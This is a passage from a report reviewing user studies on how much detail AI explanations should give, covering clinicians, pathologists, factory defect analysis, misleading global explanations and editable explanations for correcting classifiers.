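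Eight clinicians, half of whom had seen the first version, then tried the second. This time the tool predicted a high risk of dropping out for a patient whom one of them called "relatively bread and butter". The clinicians wanted to know what had produced the score. The same clinician also wondered what kind of patient would get a low one, which is a question about the whole model. So an unexpected output can prompt global questions as well as local ones, even from people who had no interest in the model until then.

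Jacobs and colleagues conclude that busy clinicians need explanations on demand rather than for every decision. They think these explanations should compare the AI's recommendation with standard care, since participants often abandoned recommendations that conflicted with what they knew. They also cite research showing that clinicians ignore or override alerts that arrive at a bad moment.

The evidence is limited because the clinicians all came through one academic medical centre, the patient was fictional, and nobody used the tool in a real appointment. Still, what the clinicians said they would do matches the IBM interviewee's doubt that a busy doctor would stop to read about AI.

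Relying on colleagues' judgement also saves attention. In 2025 Sophie Claxton and Blackwell extended the attention investment model to two people. As Blackwell describes it in *Publications*, one person, perhaps a young relative, writes scripts that make online services easier for someone else to use. A hospital can similarly ask one person to study a tool for everyone. An eight-hour review takes as much staff time as giving 48 doctors a ten-minute lesson each, and the reviewer can go into far more depth. The doctors would still need to hear about the tool's main weaknesses.

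### An unexpected grade

Surprise also mattered in an experiment with students. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied an online course in which students graded one another's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh graders, lenient graders and inaccurate ones. Each student saw one of three messages:

- **Low transparency:** one sentence giving the grade and describing it as the grade the student received from peers.
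- **Medium transparency:** the grade, a statement that the system had adjusted it for the graders' bias and accuracy, and the name of the statistical procedure.
- **High transparency:** the medium message, plus the grades that individual peers had given and how the algorithm had adjusted them.

Students had also graded their own essays. Kizilcec treated a grade as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the student's own. Of the 120 participants, 103 had both grades. The table gives their average trust in the grading system on a scale from 0 to 6.

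| Message | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium transparency | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High transparency | 2.77 | 3.89 |

With the low-transparency message, disappointed students trusted the system much less than the others did. The medium message removed this gap, and the high-transparency message brought it back. Kizilcec concludes that designers should provide "not too little and not too much" transparency.

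The study didn't test whether a global explanation should be of medium length, because nobody saw a longer account of the algorithm. The medium message was a short global explanation that described how the system calculated everybody's grade. The high-transparency message repeated it and added details of the student's own grade, which made it partly a local explanation. The low-transparency message was also less sound than the others, since it described an adjusted grade as the grade that peers had given.

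The study also measured trust without testing understanding. Its trust score was the average of four ratings by students: how fair the grading was, how accurate it was, how far they trusted their peers to grade fairly, and how well they thought they understood the calculation. Some of the disappointed students who saw the individual grades may have understood the system better and trusted it less, which would be reasonable if they discovered that the adjustment had lowered their marks.

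Students who saw the high-transparency message rated their own understanding lower than those who saw the medium one. Kizilcec suggests that the extra information may have confused them, or drawn their attention from the procedure back to the disappointing result. He also notes that people may protect their self-esteem by blaming a bad grade on not understanding the system. The explanation about attention fits the incident that inspired the study. Students in a large class were upset that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical adjustment, but were upset again when they saw their original and adjusted grades.

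The groups were small, averaging 17 students in each of the table's six cells, so the exact figures are uncertain. The wording may have mattered as much as the amount of information, because the medium message presented the adjustment as a correction for bias, which is reassuring even to someone who doesn't know how it works. Still, Kizilcec found no effect of transparency among students who got roughly the grade they expected, and he thinks they had less reason to read the message closely. If so, a short global explanation is most useful where people can find it just after an output surprises them.

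### Wanting detail before using it

People may also misjudge how much detail they'll want. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, built an "E-meter" that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. They recruited 100 people online and analysed the answers of 74, excluding the rest because of their responses to open-ended questions. Each participant used two versions of the E-meter, each time writing at least 100 words about an emotional experience. One version showed only a meter for the whole text, while the other also coloured each word according to how positive or negative the model rated it.

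Before using either version, participants watched animations of both with Latin filler text. They expected the word-by-word version to be slightly more accurate, rating it 4.57 on average, compared with 4.24 for the other. After using both, they split evenly, with 37 preferring each, and they trusted the two about equally.

Springer and Whittaker call the meter-only version "global" because it gave one score for the whole text. A global explanation usually describes how the model works overall, which a score alone doesn't do. The coloured words were a local explanation, because they explained a single score. The study therefore compares a local explanation with none, and can't show how people react to a short or long account of the whole model.

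The reasons people gave are more useful than the vote. Thirteen called the colours distracting or something similar, though a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. Others noticed mistakes. One participant had expressed their most negative thought with the word "isolated", but the system marked it as unimportant, and the participant "couldn't get past that". Hiding the detail made the model look more sophisticated than it was to about a quarter of those who preferred the plain meter. They believed that it took the context of their writing into account, but both versions ran on the same model, which only added up the weights of individual words.

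In a second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students while they used the meter. Several assumed the score was simply a ratio of positive to negative words, and were puzzled when a text with mostly green words got a negative score. One student worked out that a strong word such as "upset" could outweigh several mildly positive ones. A one-sentence global explanation, such as "strong words count for more than mild ones", would probably have prevented some of the others' confusion. Another student, after seeing every word coloured, tried to click for more and asked for "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does".

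Sometimes people don't want even a short explanation. Springer and Whittaker cite research from 2012 in which users of Google's search suggestions felt that explanations took more effort to process than they were worth. The attention investment model would predict this, since someone who gets a bad search suggestion can just ignore it.

### Showing more on request

Springer and Whittaker propose progressive disclosure, which means showing a short explanation first and more detail when the reader asks for it. Designers have long used the same idea for software controls. For example, early word processors hid advanced functions so that beginners would make fewer mistakes. The usual argument, found on the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen's site UX Tigers, is that this spares beginners a confusing screen and adds only one click for experts.

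For the E-meter, Springer and Whittaker suggest starting with the score alone. The first button press would show a sentence explaining that the score comes from the positive and negative weights of the words. The second would show the few words that contributed most, and further presses could show the remaining words, how the researchers collected the data, or a summary of the model. Springer and Whittaker didn't test this sequence.

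Andrea Bunt, who led the research on search suggestions, later tested progressive disclosure with a colleague. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people descriptions of the data used to train AI systems. The descriptions were either summaries or detailed accounts, and people either saw the whole description at once or opened it in steps. Descriptions of training data are a form of global explanation, so this study is more relevant to how much to say about a whole model than the two before it.

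People preferred the detailed descriptions, although these took more mental effort. The detailed versions also increased people's trust in the systems and their sense that the systems were fair and that they understood them. Disclosure in steps did not effectively reduce the mental effort, but people felt that they learned more with it. (A project page by one of the authors, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, reports that people preferred summaries and that disclosure in steps kept the effort low. The published paper contradicts it on both points and is the better source.)

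*Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), a workshop paper on the same study, reports that even the detailed descriptions took only moderate effort, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale. The paper warns that participants may have felt they understood more than they did. Asking them to list each system's advantages and disadvantages turned out to be a limited test of understanding, because people could draw different but equally defensible conclusions from the same description. Participants also read some parts of the detailed descriptions and overlooked others.

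The preference for detail doesn't necessarily conflict with the clinicians' impatience. Participants were there to read the descriptions and assess the systems, and they had no patients waiting. They were more like someone deciding whether to buy a product than someone using it repeatedly during a working day. The study shows that people can value a long global explanation when their task is to read it, but it doesn't show that they would open one between other tasks.

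Progressive disclosure may not reduce effort in such a study. It saves time only when people leave some of the detail closed, and participants whose task is to assess a system have good reason to open everything. Suppose a summary takes 20 seconds to read and the detail behind it takes ten minutes. If one reader in 20 opens the detail, the average reading time is 50 seconds. If everyone opens it, the average is 620 seconds, which is 20 seconds more than reading the detail without a summary.

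Another way to reduce effort is to simplify the detail itself. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) compares charts that explain a model with varying accuracy. The simplest charts take the least mental effort to read but are the least accurate, and the most accurate ones take the most effort. The paper's own method produces charts that are much more accurate than the simplest ones and easier to read than the most detailed.

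Many busy readers will never open the second layer, so the first has to be good enough to act on. On the factory's screen, the new supplier therefore belongs in the first sentence, and the history of the training data can go behind the button.

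## Detail needed to judge a system's quality

People who judge a system, before buying it or while it runs, are the most likely to open the second layer. The detail they need there depends on what they are trying to find out.

| Task | Detail it needs |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to adopt a system | What it is for, what information it uses, who supplied the right answers in its training data, and how it compares with the people who do the job now |
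| Knowing where it fails | Results for each kind of case that users recognise, the usual direction of the mistakes, and what to do about them |
| Noticing a wrong rule | The direction and rough size of every feature's effect, including minor features, in a form that an expert in the subject can read |

Only the search for a wrong rule requires much detail about how the model turns inputs into outputs.

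### What pathologists asked first

For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI assistant's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know far more about the assistant than the reasons for particular predictions. They compared it to a colleague they might ask for a second opinion, whose standards they would want to know.

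A follow-up by Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, sorts their requests into four kinds:

- **Capabilities and limitations:** how well the assistant does overall, and on cases that people find difficult.
- **Functionality:** what information it uses, such as whether it has the patient's history.
- **Medical point of view:** who supplied the right answers in the training data, and whether it tends to grade cancers as more or less severe.
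- **Design objective:** what the developers optimised it for, such as missing as few cancers as possible or raising few false alarms.

All of this is global information, but none of it requires a decision tree or a ranking of features, and the answers could fit on a page or two. They are harder to write than their length suggests. When the team tried its list of questions on the developers of another model, an engineer described the inputs as "images and metadata", which was true but useless to a doctor. The team got a better answer when it asked which information a doctor would normally consider that the model did not receive. The engineer then mentioned, for example, that the developers had not trained the model on how a disease progresses over time.

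Who supplied the right answers for testing mattered more than an engineer might expect. Many of the pathologists who later used the prostate assistant valued knowing that its developers had tested it against the judgement of specialists in urological cancers rather than general pathologists. One of them might otherwise have been more inclined to ignore the assistant.

### Turning weaknesses into advice

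Cai and colleagues wrote their introduction for a study in which 20 pathologists graded biopsies with and without the assistant. They found that standard performance figures were little help because pathologists didn't know their own error rates on each kind of case, so they couldn't work out when the assistant was likely to do better.

The team therefore compared the model with general pathologists. One of its main advantages was telling the lowest grade of cancer from the next one up, where it could help pathologists avoid grading too high. In the introduction, the team advised pathologists who were unsure between these two grades to consider the assistant's suggestion carefully when it had chosen the lower one.

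In feedback from 17 participants, this was the most useful part of the introduction. But only nine of them mentioned it when asked what they remembered, although everyone had received a short weekly reminder. With the assistant, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without the assistant, the two groups scored 71% and 69%, which was not a significant difference. The researchers made this comparison only after the study, and the nine may have paid more attention to everything about the assistant. Still, the similar scores without the assistant suggest that the nine weren't just better pathologists.

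Even short advice like this is expensive to produce. The pathologists wanted to know how the model handled difficult kinds of tissue, such as crushed samples. The team couldn't say, because the model's task was to predict a grade and the experts who labelled the data had recorded only grades, not these features. The team paid for the extra labels later, when progress on the model had slowed and they hoped that studying particular kinds of error would help. A hospital that wants results for its own difficult cases should ask for them before it signs a contract, since it's possible that nobody has measured them.

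Some weaknesses are strange enough to need their own warning. The model sometimes marked half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, which no pathologist would do. A doctor who sees this without warning may stop trusting good predictions. Each engineer knew about some of these oddities, but nobody had a full list until the team had to write the introduction.

### A sentence that sells the system

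An explanation can also make people adopt a system without helping them judge it. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) had 449 people run a lemonade stand in an online game with small cash rewards. Each game day, participants saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons, then decided how many cups to make. From the third day, an adviser suggested a number, and they could take it or keep their own.

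Everyone received advice of the same quality, but the sentence that introduced it varied. One group read only that an algorithm recommended, say, six cups. A second group also read that the algorithm used several years of data from lemonade stands. A third group's sentence listed the player's previous sales and market demand as well as the lemonade stand data. A fourth group read the second group's sentence with the words "with 90 percent certainty" added. A fifth group believed the advice came from a human expert.

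On the first day, 73% of the people who saw the certainty figure took the advice, compared with an average of 57% in the other groups. The bare statement about several years of data made no significant difference. The advice was then perfect for four days, and adoption rose in every group. On day seven the advice failed badly, recommending ten cups when nobody bought any. The next day, adoption fell by 41% among people who saw no explanation, but by only 21% among those who saw the certainty figure and 16% among those who saw the longer list of data.

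The longer list named the same kinds of data every day, so in this report's terms it was a very brief global explanation, although Ben David and colleagues treat it as similar to a local one. The study is good evidence that one sentence can change whether people adopt a system and whether they keep using it after a mistake.

This is not evidence that the sentence improved their judgement. The advice was equally good in every group, so participants had no better reason to accept it with one label than another. People shown the certainty figure on the first day also had no way to check it. Buyers should test such a figure on their own cases, especially when it comes from the seller.

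### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was among the most accurate models. But a more readable model, made of rules, included a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk.

Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the rule was alarming, although the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that lowered their death rate. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it might well contain the same rule, and they couldn't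 tell what else it contained.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues told this story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* in 2015 and returned to the pneumonia data with a model that was both accurate and readable. It has a chart for each feature, and a patient's score is the sum of the values read from the charts:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j,k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, $f_j$ is the chart for feature $j$, and the last sum covers a few pairs of interacting features. The charts are the model itself, not an approximation of it. The chart for asthma showed that having asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. A doctor could see that this was wrong without knowing any machine learning.

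A ranking of the top features might well have hidden the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asthma takes 0.5 off a patient's score and that one patient in ten has asthma. The average effect is then −0.05, so patients with asthma are 0.45 below the average and the others are 0.05 above it. A common measure of importance is the average size of these differences:

$$0.1 \times 0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.09$$

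If age typically moves a score up or down by 1, it is about 11 times as important as asthma. Asthma could easily miss a list of the top five features because so few patients have it, even though the rule could be fatal for those who do. If asthma did make the list, a doctor would probably approve, since asthma ought to matter. But asthma would have the same importance score of 0.09 in a model with the medically sensible rule, which *adds* 0.5 for asthma.

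A small surrogate tree would probably leave asthma out for the same reason. To catch the rule, a doctor needs to know the direction of every effect. The pneumonia data had 46 features, so a doctor could check a list with one line for each, such as "asthma: lowers risk", in less than eight minutes at ten seconds a line. The list would still miss some rules that depend on two features at once, which the charts for pairs can show.

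The method also depends on the reader. Someone who didn't know that asthma is dangerous would have overlooked the line, and an expert may wrongly reject a rule that is surprising but true.

### Finding the cause of defective chips

A global explanation can also help a factory control the quality of its products by showing what is wrong with them. For *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) worked with Hitachi ABB, which makes power semiconductors in Switzerland. One type of transistor chip it makes goes through 200 processes, and only a test at the end shows whether the chip works. The researchers had 3,614 measurements for each of 1,197 batches, about 1.8 million chips in total, and each batch's yield, the share of chips that passed. The company rescaled the yields from 0 to 100 to keep the real figures secret.

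The method builds a global explanation out of local ones:

1. Train a model to predict a batch's yield from its measurements.
2. For each batch, divide the gap between its predicted yield and the average prediction into a contribution from each measurement. These contributions are called SHAP values.
3. For each measurement, ignore the plus and minus signs and average the contributions over all batches. Then add up the averages for all measurements from the same process.
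4. For the processes with the highest totals, go back to the signed contributions and average them for each machine.

With $\varphi_j^{(i)}$ for the contribution of measurement $j$ in batch $i$, and $M$ for the number of batches, the importance of process $k$ is

$$\Theta_k = \sum_{j \in k} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left|\varphi_j^{(i)}\right|$$

Ignoring the signs prevents opposite effects from cancelling out, as they can in a partial dependence curve.

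Of the 200 processes, 159 had negligible importance. The most important was an implantation process, which changes the electrical properties of the silicon, at 4.18, followed by an etching process at 2.30. The engineers could use these scores to decide which processes to examine, but not what to change. Although they couldn't adjust the measurements directly, they could choose which machine did the work, and the machines' average effects differed widely. In etching, for example, the best machine added an average of 1.57 points to the predicted yield and the worst subtracted 13.48.

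These were only correlations, so the company ran an experiment on 24 new wafers, the thin slices of silicon it cuts into chips. It divided them into four groups of six and treated them identically except for the two machines.

| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Rescaled yield |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | Worst | 38.2 |
| Best | Worst | 50.6 |
| Worst | Best | 85.7 |
| Best | Best | 86.0 |

Together, the two best machines reduced chip losses by 21.7% compared with the average for past batches. Engineers also suggested causes. Some etching machines had a loading mechanism that scratched the wafers, and the two worst implantation machines were prone to particles that contaminated the wafers. When the company later used the method on a different chip, losses fell by 51.3%, though this before-and-after comparison had no control group.

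The experiment also shows how a correct ranking can mislead. Implantation ranked higher than etching, but changing the etching machine alone raised the yield by 47.5 points, against 12.4 for changing the implantation machine. The factory had used its bad implantation machines more often, so they accounted for more of the variation across past batches. A manager could easily have read this ranking of past effects as a forecast of what each change would achieve.

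Simpler models would have been easier to read, but they missed the etching problem. A linear model gave no weight to any measurement from that etching process, and a decision tree suggested that the worst etching machine did no harm. An evaluator who insists on a readable model should therefore check that it fits the data about as well as a complex one.

The method can't find a cause that never varies. If an oven always runs at the wrong temperature, the data contain no batches made at the right temperature to compare. It also can't identify a cause the factory doesn't record, such as poor material from a supplier.

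### Other factories

A small decision tree can be enough if its developers make it accurate. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a chip maker whose engineers wanted a decision tree because they were comfortable reading one. Using an accurate neural network to help train the tree raised its performance by about 13%. The top features included certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

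More recent work tries to give factory staff something more specific than a ranking. *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises an earlier project for only selecting important features, and draws one curve per case to find the best range for each selected setting, which an operator can use directly. *Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis* (2025) deals with wafers that take different routes through a factory. It judges a step by considering the best route that a wafer could have taken afterwards.

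### Heat maps for inspectors

An inspector checking a circuit board on a screen needs to know where on the board to look. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested this with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Each had up to 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had defects. All saw an AI system's quality score for each board, and about half also saw a heat map highlighting the areas the system had flagged as possibly defective.

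| Average result | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Share of defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Time per image | 5.01 seconds | 4.88 seconds |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a worker's accuracy on sound boards and on defective boards, so a worker who approved everything would get 50%. The heat maps helped workers find about 26 of the 28 defective boards instead of 23, without slowing them down.

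The AI system's own results imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 images, so the workers with heat maps corrected only about half a mistake more per person than the others. The heat maps mostly helped people accept correct predictions, since workers who had them wrongly overruled the system on about three images instead of 13.

The same researchers ran a second experiment in which 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but didn't make the system's mistakes easier to catch. Radiologists who had heat maps overruled 50.8% of its wrong predictions, while those who didn't overruled 57.7%.

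Other studies are less encouraging. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of such maps, found that they often had no effect or made performance worse. They helped less often with tasks about the image than with tasks about the AI system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports both positive and negative effects of explanations and displays of uncertainty.

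A heat map is also little help in deciding whether to buy the system. After 200 boards, a worker has seen 200 heat maps but still has no account of which kinds of defect the system tends to miss. The Siemens experiment didn't test global explanations, and the workers knew only that the system could make mistakes, not how accurate it was.

### Explanations that hide the problem

An evaluator usually relies on someone else's explanation, and that person may want the system to pass. In *How do I fool you?* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed that a global explanation can be accurate by the usual measure and still mislead. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then produced sets of rules that closely matched its decisions but mentioned only features people would accept, such as whether a defendant had previously failed to appear in court.

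This works because the acceptable features are correlated with the objectionable ones, much as the night shift could stand in for the new supplier at the factory. Law students were far more willing to trust the model after reading the misleading rules than after reading rules that mentioned race and gender. More detail of the same kind would not have helped them, since a longer set of rules can also leave out race and gender.

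A fidelity score can't reveal this deception, but two checks that don't require an explanation from the seller can help. An evaluator who can run the model can change only the race or gender in each case and see whether the output changes. If evaluators have only the outputs, they can compare results for different groups, which also detects a model that uses race indirectly.

Expertise in machine learning doesn't reliably prevent misplaced trust either. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, also from 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools and surveyed 197 others. The researchers had planted faults in the data, for example by replacing missing ages with the average age. Many participants trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some noticed a suspicious pattern but then came up with a reason it might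 be right.

One of those tools drew the same kind of chart that exposed the asthma rule. The doctors had an advantage because they knew what the chart ought to look like, whereas the data scientists were looking at income figures, where almost any pattern can seem plausible. A team that wants to find faults should therefore ask an expert in the subject to write down the expected direction of each effect *before* seeing the charts. The expert will then find it hard to overlook a surprise and harder to explain it away than if they had written nothing down.

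### What test cases add

A global explanation describes what a model does, but someone still has to find out whether that is right. The standard check is to test the model on held-out cases, which are cases with known answers that the developers kept out of the training data. This catches a model that has only memorised its training cases, but it misses a wrong rule that also works on the held-out cases.

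Samek and Müller call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900. Hans got about 90% of the answers right by watching the questioner's reactions. The image model that relied on copyright tags to recognise horses had won a well-known competition. It also recognised boats by the water and trains by the rails. The test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures and had the same tags. Neither the organisers nor the participants noticed this for years. To test whether the model could recognise boats without water, a picture of a boat on a trailer would have been more useful than another thousand pictures of boats at sea.

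The asthma rule would pass even a stricter check that tested patients with asthma separately. The held-out patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so the model's predictions of low risk for them would have been correct. To see the danger, someone had to know how hospitals had treated these patients and that using the model might change that treatment.

Testing a model on subgroups is a good way to find where it is inaccurate. Suppose the factory's model is right about 960 of 1,000 parts, and 15 of its 40 mistakes are among the 30 parts made from the new supplier's material in a hot oven and dry air. The model is 96% accurate overall but 50% accurate on those 30 parts. A decision tree shows that the model passes all 30, but not that half of them should have failed.

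A good score on a small subgroup can make a model look more reliable than it is. If a model gets all 30 parts in a subgroup right, its true error rate for parts of that kind could still be nearly 10%. A common rule of thumb is that after $n$ cases without a mistake, the error rate is probably below $3/n$. An evaluator should therefore ask for the number of cases alongside every percentage.

After a factory adopts the model, inspectors who examine only the parts it flags will find its false alarms but never the defects it misses. To find those, the factory can also inspect a random sample of passed parts. If it samples 75 and all of them are sound, the share of defects among passed parts is probably below 4%. The factory can repeat the sample after a software update, or when it starts using a new supplier, to check whether that is still true.

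## Detail needed to correct a system or work with it

Once the factory knows which defects its model misses, someone has to correct the model or work around it. Researchers call correcting the model debugging, even when the person doing it is not a programmer. Debugging requires an explanation that shows which parts of the system a person can change and what each change does. People who work around a system change their own behaviour instead, so they may need only a few reliable rules about what to give it and where it fails.

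### Fifteen minutes on how a radio works

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a lesson on how a system works helps people correct it. Sixty-two people used an internet radio for five days. A listener named an artist, and the radio played songs by similar artists. If the choices were poor, the listener could rate songs, say that one was too mellow, tell the radio to prefer or avoid a style, or rule out everything from the 1980s.

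Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on these controls. Thirty people, chosen at random, had another 15-minute lesson on how the recommender worked. For example, everyone learned that they could steer a station with descriptive words, but only this group learned that the system took its descriptions from sources such as music charts and Facebook pages. They also learned how it decided that two artists were similar and which qualities of the sound it measured.

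The researchers then asked six questions about how to get a particular result, such as which of four actions would make a station play more artists like the Beatles. The group with the extra lesson did better, and was still ahead five days later. Using the radio didn't make up for missing the lesson, since neither group's average score changed significantly over the five days. Even so, the group without the lesson became more confident that they understood the system. Their ratings of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the other group's final 5.3.

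It is less clear that the lesson improved the music. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their playlists, and people who understood the radio better at the end were not significantly more satisfied. People whose understanding improved most during the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the radio had been worth the effort, but improvement accounted for only about 7% of the variation in those answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, although the paper's abstract describes it as significant.

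It's also possible that people who got good results kept experimenting and so learned more. Kulesza and colleagues doubt this, because people who made more adjustments improved more only if they had taken the extra lesson. But the lesson may have helped people learn from their own adjustments. Some complaints had nothing to do with understanding, since the radio had songs by about 5,300 artists and no correction could add more music.

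People who took the lesson found the radio no more demanding to use than those who didn't, and 22 of the 30 became more confident with computers in general, compared with 16 of the 32 others. When people picked words to describe the radio, those without the lesson chose "confusing" and "complex", while those who took it were more likely to choose "simplistic".

### Explanations that people can edit

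The radio did not explain itself during use, so listeners had to remember the lesson and guess what each correction had done. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tried to fix this by making the explanation and the controls the same thing. Their principles for explaining a system follow from their earlier music study: be sound, be complete, but don't overwhelm. They added four for letting people correct it:

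- **Be actionable:** people should be able to edit the explanation, and the edit should change the system.
- **Be reversible:** people should be able to undo a change that makes things worse.
- **Always honour feedback:** people stop giving corrections to a system that seems to ignore them.
- **Show small changes:** people should see what each correction did, even if it did very little.

The researchers built a program that looks like an email inbox and sorts messages about hockey from messages about baseball. It starts with each topic's share of the messages already labelled, multiplies this by the probability of each word in the new message, and picks the topic with the higher result. The probability of word $w$ in topic $c$ is

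$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x \left(p_{xc} + F_{xc}\right)}$$

where $F_{wc}$ is the number of times the word has appeared in messages labelled with that topic, and the sum covers every word the program uses. The term $p_{wc}$ is normally 1, so that a word that has not yet appeared in a topic doesn't get a probability of zero.

Users see these probabilities as a pair of bars for each word, one bar per topic, and can drag a bar to change $p_{wc}$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program uses ten words, which have appeared 90 times in total in the hockey messages, and that four of those were "stanley", as in the Stanley Cup. The probability of "stanley" is $(1+4)/(10+90)$, or 5%. If a user drags the bar until $p_{wc}$ rises from 1 to 11, the probability becomes $(11+4)/(20+90)$, or about 14%, as if the word had appeared ten more times. When the user labels more messages,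 the program rescales $p_{wc}$ so that the new counts don't gradually outweigh the correction.

Users can add or remove words without needing the formula, and arrows show how each change affects the program's confidence in its predictions.

The researchers kept the explanation short by simplifying the model instead of leaving out details. The program starts with only the ten most informative words because, in tests, it had done about as well with ten as with 50.

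### What the editable explanation achieved

Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. The program started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. One group had the explanations and could edit the words, while the other could only label messages, which is how people usually correct such a program.

| Average result | Labels only (37 people) | Editable explanations (40 people) |
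|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | not possible | 61 |
| Program's score with a short list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Program's score with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Person's understanding of the program (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The program's F1 score combines the share of its choices for a topic that are right with the share of that topic's messages it finds, and a perfect score is 1. With the short list, which people used during the experiment, each action by someone who could edit the explanations raised the score about twice as much as an action by someone who could only label messages.

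The group that had only labelled messages did better in the fourth row, which compares the programs after the researchers retrained them, once the experiment was over, on every word in the messages each person had labelled. That group had supplied almost four times as many labels in the same half hour. When people can label quickly and there are plenty of messages, labelling may be the better way to correct a system. Editing words is more useful when examples are scarce, for instance when someone wants a new email folder to work before many messages for it have arrived. The word controls may also have distracted people from labelling. Three people who had them labelled nothing, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56 messages.

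The paper reports the last row as a 52% increase in understanding, which overstates what people had learned. In the test, people had to say why the program would sort certain messages as it did, and only the group with editable explanations had a chart of the important words in front of them. Much of their advantage came from words with no obvious connection to the topic, which the chart would have shown them. The result shows that people could read the chart, but doesn't show that they would remember it. It is still useful, since someone correcting a real system would also have the explanation on the screen.

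One part of the explanation, a bar graph, showed that the program favours the topic with more labelled messages, but people with the explanations averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about this. They could edit the words directly but not the graph, which may be why they paid it less attention.

### When people can't change anything

Kulesza and colleagues say that people ignore an explanation when they can't see how it would benefit them, as the attention investment model predicts. Participants in the earlier music study had said they would pay attention to explanations only if this helped them control the recommendations. By contrast, several people in the labels-only group asked for explanations without knowing that the other group had them. They had half an hour of corrections to make and didn't know which ones would help, and one said the program would have been easier to work with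 "if we knew how it made predictions".

People lose interest in how a system works when nothing they might do depends on the explanation, but they can care without being able to change the system. The participants who questioned Schmude and colleagues about the Austrian employment system could not change it, but they asked a lot about its inputs. Someone scored by such a system might want to correct a wrong entry in their record or contest a decision. The factory's inspectors can't change the model either, but they can choose which of the parts it passes to examine by hand.

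A team that adds an explanation to a product should first decide what it wants readers to do differently. Kulesza and colleagues suspect, though they did not test it, that explanations would frustrate people who could see what was wrong but had no way to fix it.

### Better photographs for the bird app

*Help Me Help the AI* studied 20 users of the bird identification app Merlin, who could not change its model but could take better photographs. The researchers showed them four kinds of explanation for the app's identifications and asked how they would use the explanations. Fourteen wanted to learn to identify birds themselves, and seven wanted to know when to trust the app. Four wanted to learn how to give it better photographs or recordings, and three, all of whom worked with or studied AI, wanted to send more useful feedback to the developers.

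The users judged the explanations largely by what they could do with them. Many complained that a heat map just highlighted the whole bird. One asked, "Does it make you take a different photo?" The most popular explanation, chosen by 14 people, drew boxes around parts of the bird and matched each to a similar part in a photograph from the training data. People found this similar to how birdwatchers teach one another. They also wanted explanations in birdwatchers' terms, such as "wingbar" rather than "long wings".

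All four kinds were local explanations, which the researchers mocked up because they had no access to Merlin's model. The study therefore shows what people liked, but can't show whether any explanation would have led to better photographs. One user pointed out that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would teach beginners something false, a danger that a mock-up can't rule out.

Before seeing any of these explanations, the users had described what they needed in everyday use. Eight wanted the app to show its confidence. Some wanted more detail in the answer itself, such as which seconds of a recording contained which bird, so they could check it.

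One user, working alone, had come up with rules for photographs: avoid blur, show the whole bird, take it from the side, and raise the contrast if the light is poor. These rules are a practical kind of global explanation because they apply to every photograph, though they don't explain how the app recognises a bird. They may be wrong, since people can easily draw false conclusions from a few successes. The developers could test each rule on thousands of photographs and publish the ones that hold.

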